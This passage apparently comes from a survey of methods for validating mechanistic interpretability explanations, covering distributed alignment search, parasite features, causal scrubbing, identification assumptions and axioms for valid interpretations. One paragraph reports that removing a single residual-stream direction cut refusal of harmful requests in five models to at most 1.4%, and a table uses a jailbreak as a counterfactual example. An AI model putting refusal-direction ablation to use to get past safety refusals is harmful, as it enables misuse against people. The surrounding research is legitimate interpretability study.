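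A perfect match on every pair of inputs also requires the unpatched network to follow the algorithm, because patching changes nothing when an input is paired with itself. No competent model follows the gender rule, so that experiment can only show how much swaps between genders shift the model's choice of verb form. In pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters, the researchers trained a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, and copied one of the two. Swaps at the subject's last token made the verb form that the gender rule predicts much more likely. A rotation alone had a weaker effect.

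A plausible algorithm can go wrong in the same way as the implausible gender rule. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and the *MIB* benchmark suggests that the model may store whether the ones digits produce a carry. If so, copying "no carry" from $18+11$ into $27+64$ should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found a two-dimensional subspace where this intervention worked well, most clearly at layer 20.

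Removing that subspace lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The subspace may matter slightly, but the model can add almost perfectly without it. This is strong evidence against a carry variable that addition depends on, though not conclusive, because backup components may compensate.

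The researchers also mapped the two-dimensional subspace by moving randomly chosen prompts to points across it and recording how the output changed at each point. For a real feature, which tracks whether the subject's number calls for "is" or "are", the prompts already lay in the regions that produced their own answers. For the carry and gender features, the prompts separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other, and all the prompts lay in the region where the output did not change.

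The argument's weak point is that the paper does not define "unrelated" exactly. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated, but carrying a one does raise the tens digit, so the case against the carry feature depends on the experiments. The same carry signal could also change the answer by amounts other than 10, which further supports that case because one would not expect this of a variable that adds one to the tens digit. Llama may still store the carry in a non-linear form that this method cannot find.

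The steering direction in a parasite feature can be one the model uses all the time, such as grammatical number, rather than a dormant one. The patched state may also resemble an ordinary state for a different input, so measures of divergence may miss the feature.

### Parts that outscore the whole

The trained direction in GPT-2's residual stream removed more of the logit difference than the whole state did (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how such an excess arises. Let $\Delta=h_s-h_b$ be the difference between the source and base states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the state. To first order, copying along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the metric by

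$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

If the directions $d_1,\dots,d_D$ are at right angles and span the whole space, their effects sum to $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of copying the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole state only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number.

For example, let $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,4.9)$, so copying the whole state scores 1. Copying along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ moves the state by $(0.6,\,0.49)$ and scores $0.6+2.4=3$. The rest of the change is $(0.4,\,-0.49)$ and scores $0.4-2.4=-2$. The inputs do not differ in the second coordinate, but copying along this direction shifts it, and the rest of the change shifts it back.

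The largest possible ratio of part to whole depends on the angle $\theta$ between $\Delta$ and $w$. In the simple case where the metric has the same gradient direction for every pair of inputs, it is

$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\Big).$$

At 78.5 degrees, the ratio is 3. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state before the output, which is large enough to allow such an excess.

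The size of the created effect depends on the training objective. DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the effect grows, until the network gives the intended answer a probability near 1. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the total effect of the input, because every path from input to output passes through that state. Across 14 models, cross-entropy DAS exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. Training from the same initial directions with a squared error aimed at the total effect gave a median distance from it of 3.0%. Within each model family, larger models allowed a larger excess.

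Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the trained direction exceeded the total effect by about as much when they repeated the tests with pairs that differed only in number, with medians of 1.20 to 2.14 times the total effect compared with 1.17 to 2.09 before. In some of the original grammar tasks, the two subjects also differed in the noun ("senators" against "minister"), so the direction might have scored higher because it isolated number, while noun information in the rest of the state pulled the answer back. The excess also remains on new inputs, unless they differ in form from the training inputs.

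At earlier layers, the total effect is no longer the right reference, because a single position usually transmits only part of it. In the film review example in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 produced about 0.1 of the total effect, while DAS produced 0.86. The trained direction worked largely by making later heads attend more to the verb, and its effect fell to 0.09 when all later attention weights were held at their base values. Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. It also changed the output at 4,300 places where copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, though most of these changes were small.

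A squared error with the total effect as its target still gave an excess at these earlier layers. Using the whole-state effect at each location as the target brought the result close to that effect. But matching the size of the effect does not show that the direction represents the intended variable.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting any trained effect:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Because a place may matter only in combination, also measure what it adds when copied together with one other region of the same layer, and use whichever is larger on the training pairs.
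2. Report the trained effect divided by this reference, with a confidence interval. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not treat the trained effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

In each case, they also repeat the trained patch with attention frozen to see how much of its effect runs through changed attention weights.

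Comparing a method's effect with the effect of copying the whole state changes how some published rankings look. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, ranks methods by the size of their effects. On it, DAS scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as copying the whole state, depending on model size. Measuring accuracy can miss this excess, because two patches that both get every answer right have equal accuracy however far they move the logits.

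### Which check catches which failure

Each check detects one symptom, and a misleading patch may not show all of them. For example, the size comparison does not flag the diagonal patch in the three-unit network, because that patch has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state. The comparison does flag the MLP direction in GPT-2, where patching the whole block scored −8% and patching the direction scored 46.7%.

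| Check | Exposes | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the part of the direction that the next weights ignore | dormant pathways in MLP neurons | the diagonal in the three-unit network, which it cannot tell from $h_3$ |
| Measure the distance from ordinary states | states far outside the normal range | small changes that trigger a hidden pathway, and parasite features |
| Hold later neurons within their normal range | pathways that use out-of-range neurons | unusual combinations of normal values, and routes through attention |
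| Remove the subspace and retest the task | parasite features in tasks that the network performs | a real variable with a backup, which looks unused |
| Map the output across the trained subspace | parasite features whose separating and steering directions differ | effects whose size is inflated along a genuine direction |
| Copy the whole state at the same place | inflated effects, and effects at places the network does not use | a wrong direction whose effect is the right size |

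Copying the whole state would be a decisive test of the gender rule, because the state of another singular subject should leave the verb singular. It gives no clear reference for the carry, since the whole state from $18+11$ may also bring over other parts of that sum, while the hypothesis predicts a change only in the tens digit. Removing the subspace and mapping the output are more useful checks for the carry.

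## Whether the evidence picks out one explanation

Even if a patch passes every check for artefacts, its result can fit several explanations of the network. Similarly, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, they could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, and measuring the sum more precisely would not help us choose between these pairs.

Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to adopt statisticians' vocabulary for this problem. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available observations and experiments cannot tell apart. The evidence identifies an estimand if the estimand has the same value for every hypothesis in the class. For example, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, the equivalence class contains every pair with that total, so the evidence identifies the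 sum but not the first number.

Which hypotheses share a class depends on what the experimenter can do. The invented networks P and Q, for example, share a class for someone who only reads states, but not for someone who can copy single entries between runs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small, noisy networks, one with feedback connections and one a simple chain, that give exactly the same output probabilities two steps after an input. No number of trials that set the input and read that output can tell them apart. If the experimenter also records one unit in the middle, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 for the right network.

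Identifying an explanation requires ruling out the alternatives, whereas validation only checks that it fits the evidence. An explanation can have a high faithfulness score or interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even when other explanations fit the same tests. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. The effect carried over to rephrased and new questions. These results fitted two explanations equally well, that the neurons carry the answer or that they supply a constant signal on which answering depends. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly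 the same on every question, which favours the second explanation.

### What a probe, a patch and a single run can support

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level does not by itself settle a question at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a model that refuses some requests. Let $y$ record whether the model refuses and $h$ be its activations at some layer. An association means that $p(y\mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. An intervention replaces $p(y\mid h)$ in that comparison with $p(y\mid \mathrm{do}(h=\tilde h))$, where "do" means that the experimenter has overwritten $h$ with $\tilde h$. A counterfactual concerns one particular run, such as one where a jailbreak prompt got the model to comply with a harmful request.

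| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Overwriting them changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
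| Counterfactual | On this jailbreak, which change would have produced a refusal? | That change would have produced a refusal on this run | The same change works on other prompts |

A layer's activity can be associated with a refusal without causing it. For example, an earlier layer might detect a violent word and affect both this layer and the refusal by separate routes. Intervening on this layer would then leave the refusal unchanged.

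Joshi and colleagues treat patching as interventional evidence and regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strict for neural networks, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one state overwritten, and the result is the counterfactual for that edit. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. To answer "would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?", an experimenter must know which state corresponds to that recognition, and therefore which alignment map is right.

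In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of 186 claims to be stronger than the method supports. A common case was a paper using the verb "encodes" to describe a patching result.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations pass the usual tests if researchers keep looking after finding one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every validation input.

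They then looked for every way to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both its inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1.0 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only values above 0.7. A reading is valid if its gates fit together all the way to the output. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each.

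Méloux and colleagues searched in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to its place in the network, and got the same kind of result. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to neurons with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute more gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less of the network unused.

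These counts probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. A perfect circuit with a useless connection added is still perfect, so minimality tests would reject some of the 85. Requiring every variable to be 0 or 1 also creates some of the ambiguity. In the example above, a variable with three values would describe the neuron completely, without a choice between OR and AND.

Results for pretrained language models are more mixed. He and colleagues tested every individual attention head and every pair of heads in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design trained from different random seeds. They copied the heads' outputs at the last token between two versions of the name task, and counted a set as sufficient if the answer switched more than 90% of the time. Each of the five retrained models had exactly one sufficient pair, while GPT-2 small had none and needed three heads. So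 the smallest sufficient set can be unique within a model even though it differs between models with nearly equal accuracy.

Yavuz found more redundancy among neurons. Three small models were asked two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. Copying the activations of twelve neurons from a run on the first step alone made the models prefer the first step's answer ("France") to the final answer ("Paris") on 28 of the 32 questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons for each question. On 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the preferred answer.

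This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has two mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose ten neurons each push the answer by 1 unit and the model prefers the right answer by just under 4. Then any four are enough, which gives 210 minimal sets but only one explanation. Consistent with this, separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer (13 of 15 questions) than when it was more sure (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

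### Whether several explanations are a defect

Some philosophers of science expect a thing to have several good explanations, because explanations serve different purposes and simplify in different ways. A circuit and an algorithm can both be true of a network, just as a wiring diagram and a program can both be true of a computer. Méloux and colleagues exclude this case by comparing only explanations that share a purpose and a way of simplifying. They also mention a more favourable comparison from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

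*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives some evidence for the benign view. In Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, it found structurally different circuits that implemented identical functions, and it compared this to biology, where different structures often do the same job. In contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits obtained through equally defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. Lan and colleagues also describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found both partly correct, but the first two papers' methods were too different for a direct comparison.

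A pragmatist can reply that an explanation only has to predict and control the network. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test shows little about other situations unless the test excludes rivals that would pass it and then fail elsewhere. This seems right, and it suggests that having several explanations is harmless if they agree about every experiment that the claim covers. If they disagree about one, the evidence is incomplete, and that experiment should come next. For example, circuits A and B can both be sufficient, but the network can't rely only on A and also only on B, and removing A would help to decide between those two claims. Likewise, sentences in which both names occur twice help to decide between the two candidate rules for the name task.

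### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined whether researchers state what would have to be true for their evidence to single out their explanation. None of the ten papers in its first audit had a section on identifying assumptions, although six discussed some in passing. Five presented a validation score as support for a causal claim without explaining why the score identifies the cause, and three did so in part. The two that distinguished validation from identification were both studies of how validation fails, including the work by Makelov and colleagues on dormant pathways.

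Lin and Liu describe a typical substitution for each method:

| Method | Score that papers report | Assumptions that the score leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | change in the output after a patch | the chosen components account for every causal route; the patch does not open a dormant route |
| Causal abstraction | IIA | the match between network and algorithm holds under intervention; the search found a real match and not an artefact |
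| Steering with sparse autoencoders | change in behaviour when a feature is turned up | the features are the network's own and do not split into smaller ones |
| Probing with ablation | drop in performance after the ablation | the information sits in a small part of the network; the ablation removes all of it |

For activation patching, they also list the assumption that the output metric captures the property of interest.

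Two people independently coded each of the 30 papers in Lin and Liu's second audit. They again recorded no section on identifying assumptions, but this was almost inevitable because they saw only the title, abstract and publication details, and an abstract would hardly ever mention such a section. The first audit is better evidence because it also included a search of the main texts, although only one person did the coding and the papers were not a random sample. In the second audit, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between coders.

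The coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, giving the same code to only 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for this question and 0.43 for substitution. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers don't state assumptions clearly. The disagreement could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts contain too little information to code.

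They propose that a paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name its strategy for identifying the cause, and list its assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, the paper should report a test, show how the conclusions change if the assumption fails, or say what finding would count against it.

Requiring authors to state their assumptions would have caught some known errors but not others. It would have helped with sparse autoencoders, because the assumption that the features are the network's own has an obvious test, which is to train autoencoders of two sizes and compare their features. When researchers eventually did this, about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one. The requirement would have helped less with dormant pathways. Authors would have had to state that their patch activates no dormant pathway,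 but they had no established way to check this before Makelov and colleagues worked out the problem.

One of Lin and Liu's main examples is also weaker than they suggest. They fault *Interpretability in the Wild* for not stating that its circuit covers every route, but that study defined completeness, tested it and reported subsets of heads for which the circuit failed the test. The two assumptions they list for causal abstraction do not limit which alignment maps a researcher may use, so a paper could disclose both and still rely on a kind of map that fits any algorithm to any network. Requiring researchers to test their assumptions is more useful than giving them a list, because the list can include only problems that researchers already suspect.

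### Scores as averages over a chosen population

Even when the estimand is clear, an experiment only estimates it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* writes every score as an average,

$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\; i\sim\Pi}\,[\,Y(x,i)\,],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is the result of one experiment, between 0 and 1. Changing $\Pi$ changes the question. In one test, a network that recognises handwritten digits lost half of the 512 neurons in a hidden layer. The researcher then swapped neuron values between images and checked whether the full and reduced networks gave the same answer. When each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, they agreed 99.0% of the time. With a 50% chance, they agreed 68.9% of the time. Neither figure is the fidelity of the reduced network without its $\Pi$.

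An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of experiments in advance. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good gives the estimate many chances to be wrong. The paper instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value together with probability at least $1-\delta$, however many times anyone looks. The simplest version allots a share of the permitted error to each sample size $n$:

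$$\delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2},\qquad b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

The shares add up to $\delta$, and the interval at size $n$ is the average so far plus or minus $b_n$.

For example, restoring a 13-head circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small gave an average recovery of 0.972 over 2,000 prompt pairs. With $\delta=0.05$, $\delta_n$ is about $7.6\times10^{-9}$ and $b_n$ is 0.070, so the lower limit on the recovery is 0.902. A fixed-sample interval would have a half-width of 0.030. A more elaborate method that uses the scores' low variance raises the lower limit to 0.966.

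These intervals are narrow, but they don't identify a single circuit. The five circuits tested, with 3 to 13 heads, all had average recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972, and the sharper method certified a recovery of at least 0.90 for each within 120 prompt pairs. The paper states that it addresses estimation, not identification.

Searching among many candidates requires a further correction. The paper's simplest option is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With a fixed sample, scanning all 144 heads of GPT-2 small raises the number of pairs needed for a margin of 0.05 from 738 to 1,732. He and colleagues tested an uncorrected search that tries every candidate set of heads on the same prompts and reports success if any passes the threshold. For claims false by half a percentage point, this search wrongly reported success 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16%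 with 2,000. Their procedure, which accounts for the number of candidates, made no such error in 3,600 trials.

He and colleagues also connect the cost of an experiment to identification. Let $D^*$ be the average information that one well-chosen trial gives for telling the real network apart from the most similar network for which the claim is false. A procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim, with error rate $\alpha$, needs on average at least

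$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. At $\alpha=0.05$ and $D^*=0.01$, that is about 300. If $D^*$ is 0, the experiment cannot exclude some rival, and no number of trials will help.

The number of interventions needed to test a claim depends heavily on the claim's form. He and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of 223 claims that some set of at most a given number of heads is sufficient for a task. Confirming such a claim requires finding only one set that works. Showing that no smaller set works takes many more interventions, because every smaller set has to fail. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

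The same procedure showed that removing a single direction from the residual stream reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests in five models from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Certifying this took no more than 200 queries per model. The result shows that one such direction exists, but it doesn't rule out others whose removal would have the same effect.

### Testing the metrics on systems with known answers

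A confidence interval can't show whether the metric itself separates wrong explanations from correct ones. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems, each with a known correct high-level explanation. The systems included a gas made of particles, a computer chip simulated down to its transistors, and a transformer with compiled weights. For each system, they also built wrong explanations, for example by changing a rule or the map between levels. A good metric should give low error to the correct explanation and high error to the wrong ones.

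Metrics based on predicting outputs, comparing representations or decoding variables did not reliably pick out one explanation. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best, but not all of them were adequate. Six further experiments each had a subtle fault, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which compares only final outputs, detected only two of the faults.

The researchers' own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. It averages how far the network and the algorithm disagree:

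$$\mathrm{CAE}=\mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),\;\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the low-level system, $H$ is the explanation, $\tau$ and $\omega$ are the maps from the definition of causal abstraction, and $D$ measures the disagreement on the chosen high-level variables. CAE also changes low-level variables that the explanation leaves out. If those variables are irrelevant, changing them should make no difference. Without this step, CAE missed two of the six faults.

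The evidence for that step is limited because only two of the ten systems had variables that the explanation left out. On the other eight, the step had nothing to test. The researchers also designed the metric and the benchmark themselves, and they chose the error thresholds after seeing the scores. They acknowledge that CAE takes the map between levels as given, so a map complex enough to compute the algorithm itself could still pass.

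For most systems, 30 sampled interventions were enough to tell a wrong explanation from a right one, but the number needed depends on how rare the error is. In one experiment, the compiled transformer ranked the numbers in a sequence of length $\ell$, and the wrong explanation erred only when the first number was the smallest. This happens in one of every $\ell$ sequences on average, and detecting the error 95% of the time took about $2.5\ell$ interventions. By the same scaling, detecting an error that occurs on one input in a thousand would take about 2,500 interventions, and a sample of 30 would miss it about 97% of the time.

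## Tests that check every step between layers

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only final answers, but an explanation with several steps also makes a claim about every intermediate value. One way of testing these claims makes every replacement that the explanation permits and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Another compares the network with the explanation one layer at a time. The same explanation can pass one test and fail the other.

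### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a test that derives its interventions from the hypothesis being tested. Suppose a researcher believes that an attention head only signals whether a sentence repeats a name. If so, when the model processes a sentence with a repeated name, replacing the head's output with its output on another such sentence should not hurt the model's performance. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that a hypothesis permits at once.

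The researcher has to supply three things:

- the network as a graph, whose last node computes the score to explain, such as the loss on a labelled example;
- a smaller graph, the interpretation, in which each node computes some understandable property of the input;
- a correspondence that matches each node and edge of the interpretation to a node and edge of the network.

The correspondence does not state how to translate an activation into a value. The test does not need a translation because it uses the interpretation only to decide which inputs have the same value at a node.

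Redwood Research illustrates the procedure with inputs made of three numbers and a true-or-false label. According to the hypothesis, node A of the network computes whether the first number is above 3, node B whether the second is, and node D whether at least one of them is. Node C and the third number are irrelevant. Take the input (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". The test works backwards from the output:

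1. On this input D is true, so the test draws a random input on which D is also true, say (8, 0, 4).
2. On (8, 0, 4), A is true and B is false. The test draws one input on which A is true, say (4, 1, 9), and another on which B is false, say (2, 3, 8). It takes C's activation from a random input.
3. Only the first number should matter to A. The network therefore computes A from the 4 in (4, 1, 9) and from the second and third numbers of a random input. It computes B from the 3 in (2, 3, 8) and two numbers of another random input.
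4. The network computes D from these activations, and the test scores the result against the original label.

This run mixes values from six inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "true". When a node feeds several later nodes, the test treats every path from input to output separately, so the node can take a different value on each path. This makes the test stricter than swapping values in the ordinary graph, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

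The test repeats the procedure for many inputs and averages the loss. With $L_{\text{random}}$ for the loss after shuffling the labels, the share of performance kept is

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{network}}}.$$

Redwood Research first tested a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Claim 1 was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open parentheses as closed ones, and the third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. Claims 2 and 3 stated where these heads get their information. Claims 1 and 2 together kept 88% of the performance, claims 1 and 3 kept 84%, and all three kept 72%.

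A more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements, up to 51 different inputs in a single run here, so it tends to score lower. A vague hypothesis can therefore outscore a detailed one that is closer to the truth, and scores are hard to compare unless the hypotheses are about equally specific.

The second network was a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The behaviour was induction, which means predicting that B will follow A because B followed A earlier in the text. Under the standard account of how induction heads find the earlier B, the model kept only 35% of its performance in the test. Redwood Research then let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowed two more of its inputs to depend on the first layer, and treated three first-layer heads as a special case. Under this revised hypothesis, the model kept 86%. Some of the gain comes simply from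 scrambling fewer pathways, but the revisions also show that the simple account left out much of what the heads do.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of the method, wrote a few months later that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret these scores. He would have taken a score of 95% to mean that an explanation was basically correct, but he did not know what to make of 50%. The method also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, such as the repeated name and the subject of the last clause in the name task. It permits a swap only if a quantity has exactly the same value for both inputs, which is awkward when the quantity varies continuously.

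### Checking one step at a time

Locally consistent abstractions are explanations that pass a separate test at each step. For each variable $X$ of the explanation, let $f_X$ be the function that computes $X$ from the variables before it, and $g_X$ the function that the network uses at the matching place. A map $\tau$ translates network activations into values of the explanation's variables. For the activations $a$ that $g_X$ reads, the condition is

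$$f_X(\tau(a)) = \tau(g_X(a)).$$

Translating the activations and then taking the explanation's step must give the same value as taking the network's step and then translating the result. Full causal abstraction requires following each intervention through to all later variables, but this test checks only the next variable, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the size of the graphs.

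An optimiser can search for the maps, so the researcher doesn't have to know them in advance. Only the output map is fixed, and it must leave the answer unchanged. Otherwise, a map that turned every answer into 0 would let an explanation that always outputs 0 pass the test.

As with interchange interventions, the maps must be too simple to compute the explanation's variables themselves. Otherwise, any explanation with the right final answers could pass the test at every step on ordinary inputs.

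### Explanations on which the tests disagree

Suppose a network adds four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and mistakenly adds 2 to the total. The proposed explanation is that the network ignores the last number and returns the sum of the other three plus 2.

Causal scrubbing accepts this explanation. On (4, 9, 6, −1), the correct sum is 18 and the network returns 20, an error of 2. If scrubbing replaces the −1 with 1, the network returns 22, an error of 4. On (4, 9, 6, 1), the correct sum is 20, and replacing the 1 with −1 makes the network return 20, with no error. Half of the replacements change nothing and leave the error at 2, so the average error is still 2 and the score is 100%. Interchange interventions compare the explanation's answer with the network's on each run. They reject the explanation because the last number is never 0, so the two answers never agree. Causal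 scrubbing would also find the mistake if it compared the loss on each input instead of the average loss.

The second case is the invented network Q, in which $a$ is a copy of the input $x$ but has no effect on the output. The explanation being tested is that the output comes from $a$. On every ordinary run $a$ equals $x$, so each step of the explanation gives the right value and the local test accepts it. Interchange interventions reject it, because copying $a$ between runs leaves the output unchanged. Causal scrubbing also rejects it. The explanation treats the direct route from $x$ to the output as irrelevant, so causal scrubbing feeds that route a random input, and the output is then right only half the time. The local test could catch the error if it took $x$ and $a$ from different runs.

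In the third case, a network's middle unit and output are both always 0. The explanation is that the middle unit stores the input and the output is always 0. No swap can change the output, so both methods that compare only outputs accept the explanation. The local test rejects it because no map can recover the input from a constant.

| Network | Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Local test |
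|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds four numbers, plus 2 | the last number is irrelevant | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Q, which ignores $a$ | the output comes from $a$ | rejects | rejects | accepts on ordinary runs |
| always outputs 0, with a constant middle unit | the middle unit stores the input | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Causal scrubbing can also give a perfect score to an interpretation that explains nothing. If every node of the interpretation stores everything it receives, two inputs have the same value only when they are identical, so there is nothing to swap.

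### Four axioms for a valid interpretation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) combines tests of single steps with tests of the whole computation. It draws on abstract interpretation, a branch of computer science that analyses programs by running a simplified version of them.

The researcher divides the network $t$ into components $t_1,\dots,t_n$, which run in order, and writes an interpretation with matching components $h_1,\dots,h_n$. Let $t_{\le i}$ be the first $i$ components of the network, $t_{>i}$ the rest, and $h_{\le i}$ the first $i$ components of the interpretation. The researcher also supplies two maps for each stage. The map $\alpha_i$ translates activations into the interpretation's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations. An interpretation is valid with error $\epsilon$ if, for every $i$ and for inputs $x$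 from a stated distribution, each of these equations holds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{1. Prefix equivalence:}\quad & \alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\\
\text{2. Component equivalence:}\quad & \alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))\\
\text{3. Prefix replaceability:}\quad & t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))\\
\text{4. Component replaceability:}\quad & t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))
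\end{aligned}
$$

Axioms 2 and 4 test one component on input from the real network. Axioms 1 and 3 test the whole interpretation up to that component, so they include errors from earlier components. Axioms 1 and 2 compare internal values, while Axioms 3 and 4 put the interpretation's values into the network and check the final answer. Axiom 2 is close to the local condition above but permits a certain error rate.

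Comparing internal values can distinguish explanations that swapping them cannot. Suppose a network takes two positive numbers and checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$, while the explanation says it checks whether $x_0 > x_1$. The answers always agree, and two inputs with the same $x_0$ also have the same $1/x_0$, so neither causal scrubbing nor IIA can distinguish the two. Axiom 1 can if the maps must be linear. For $x_0 = 1, 2, 4$, the network's values are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A straight line that maps the first two to 1 and 2 maps the third to 2.5 instead of 4. If the maps are unrestricted, $\alpha$ could compute the reciprocal itself, and axiom 1 could no longer distinguish the two.

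### A network that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-block transformer on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)" can be true. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly. Their interpretation has three components. The first block parses the text into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 MLP neurons check whether the formula is true under particular assignments of true and false to the variables. The output layer then answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

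The table gives the error for each axiom and component. Each figure is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

| Axiom | Parsing clauses | Checking assignments | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| 2. Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 4. Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

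The parsing step matched on every test formula if "$x_0$ or $x_1$" counts as the same clause as "$x_1$ or $x_0$". If the order matters, the error is 84.9%. The interpretation is weaker on the check of assignments, where it was wrong about at least one of the 34 neurons for nearly one formula in five, though this rarely changed the answer.

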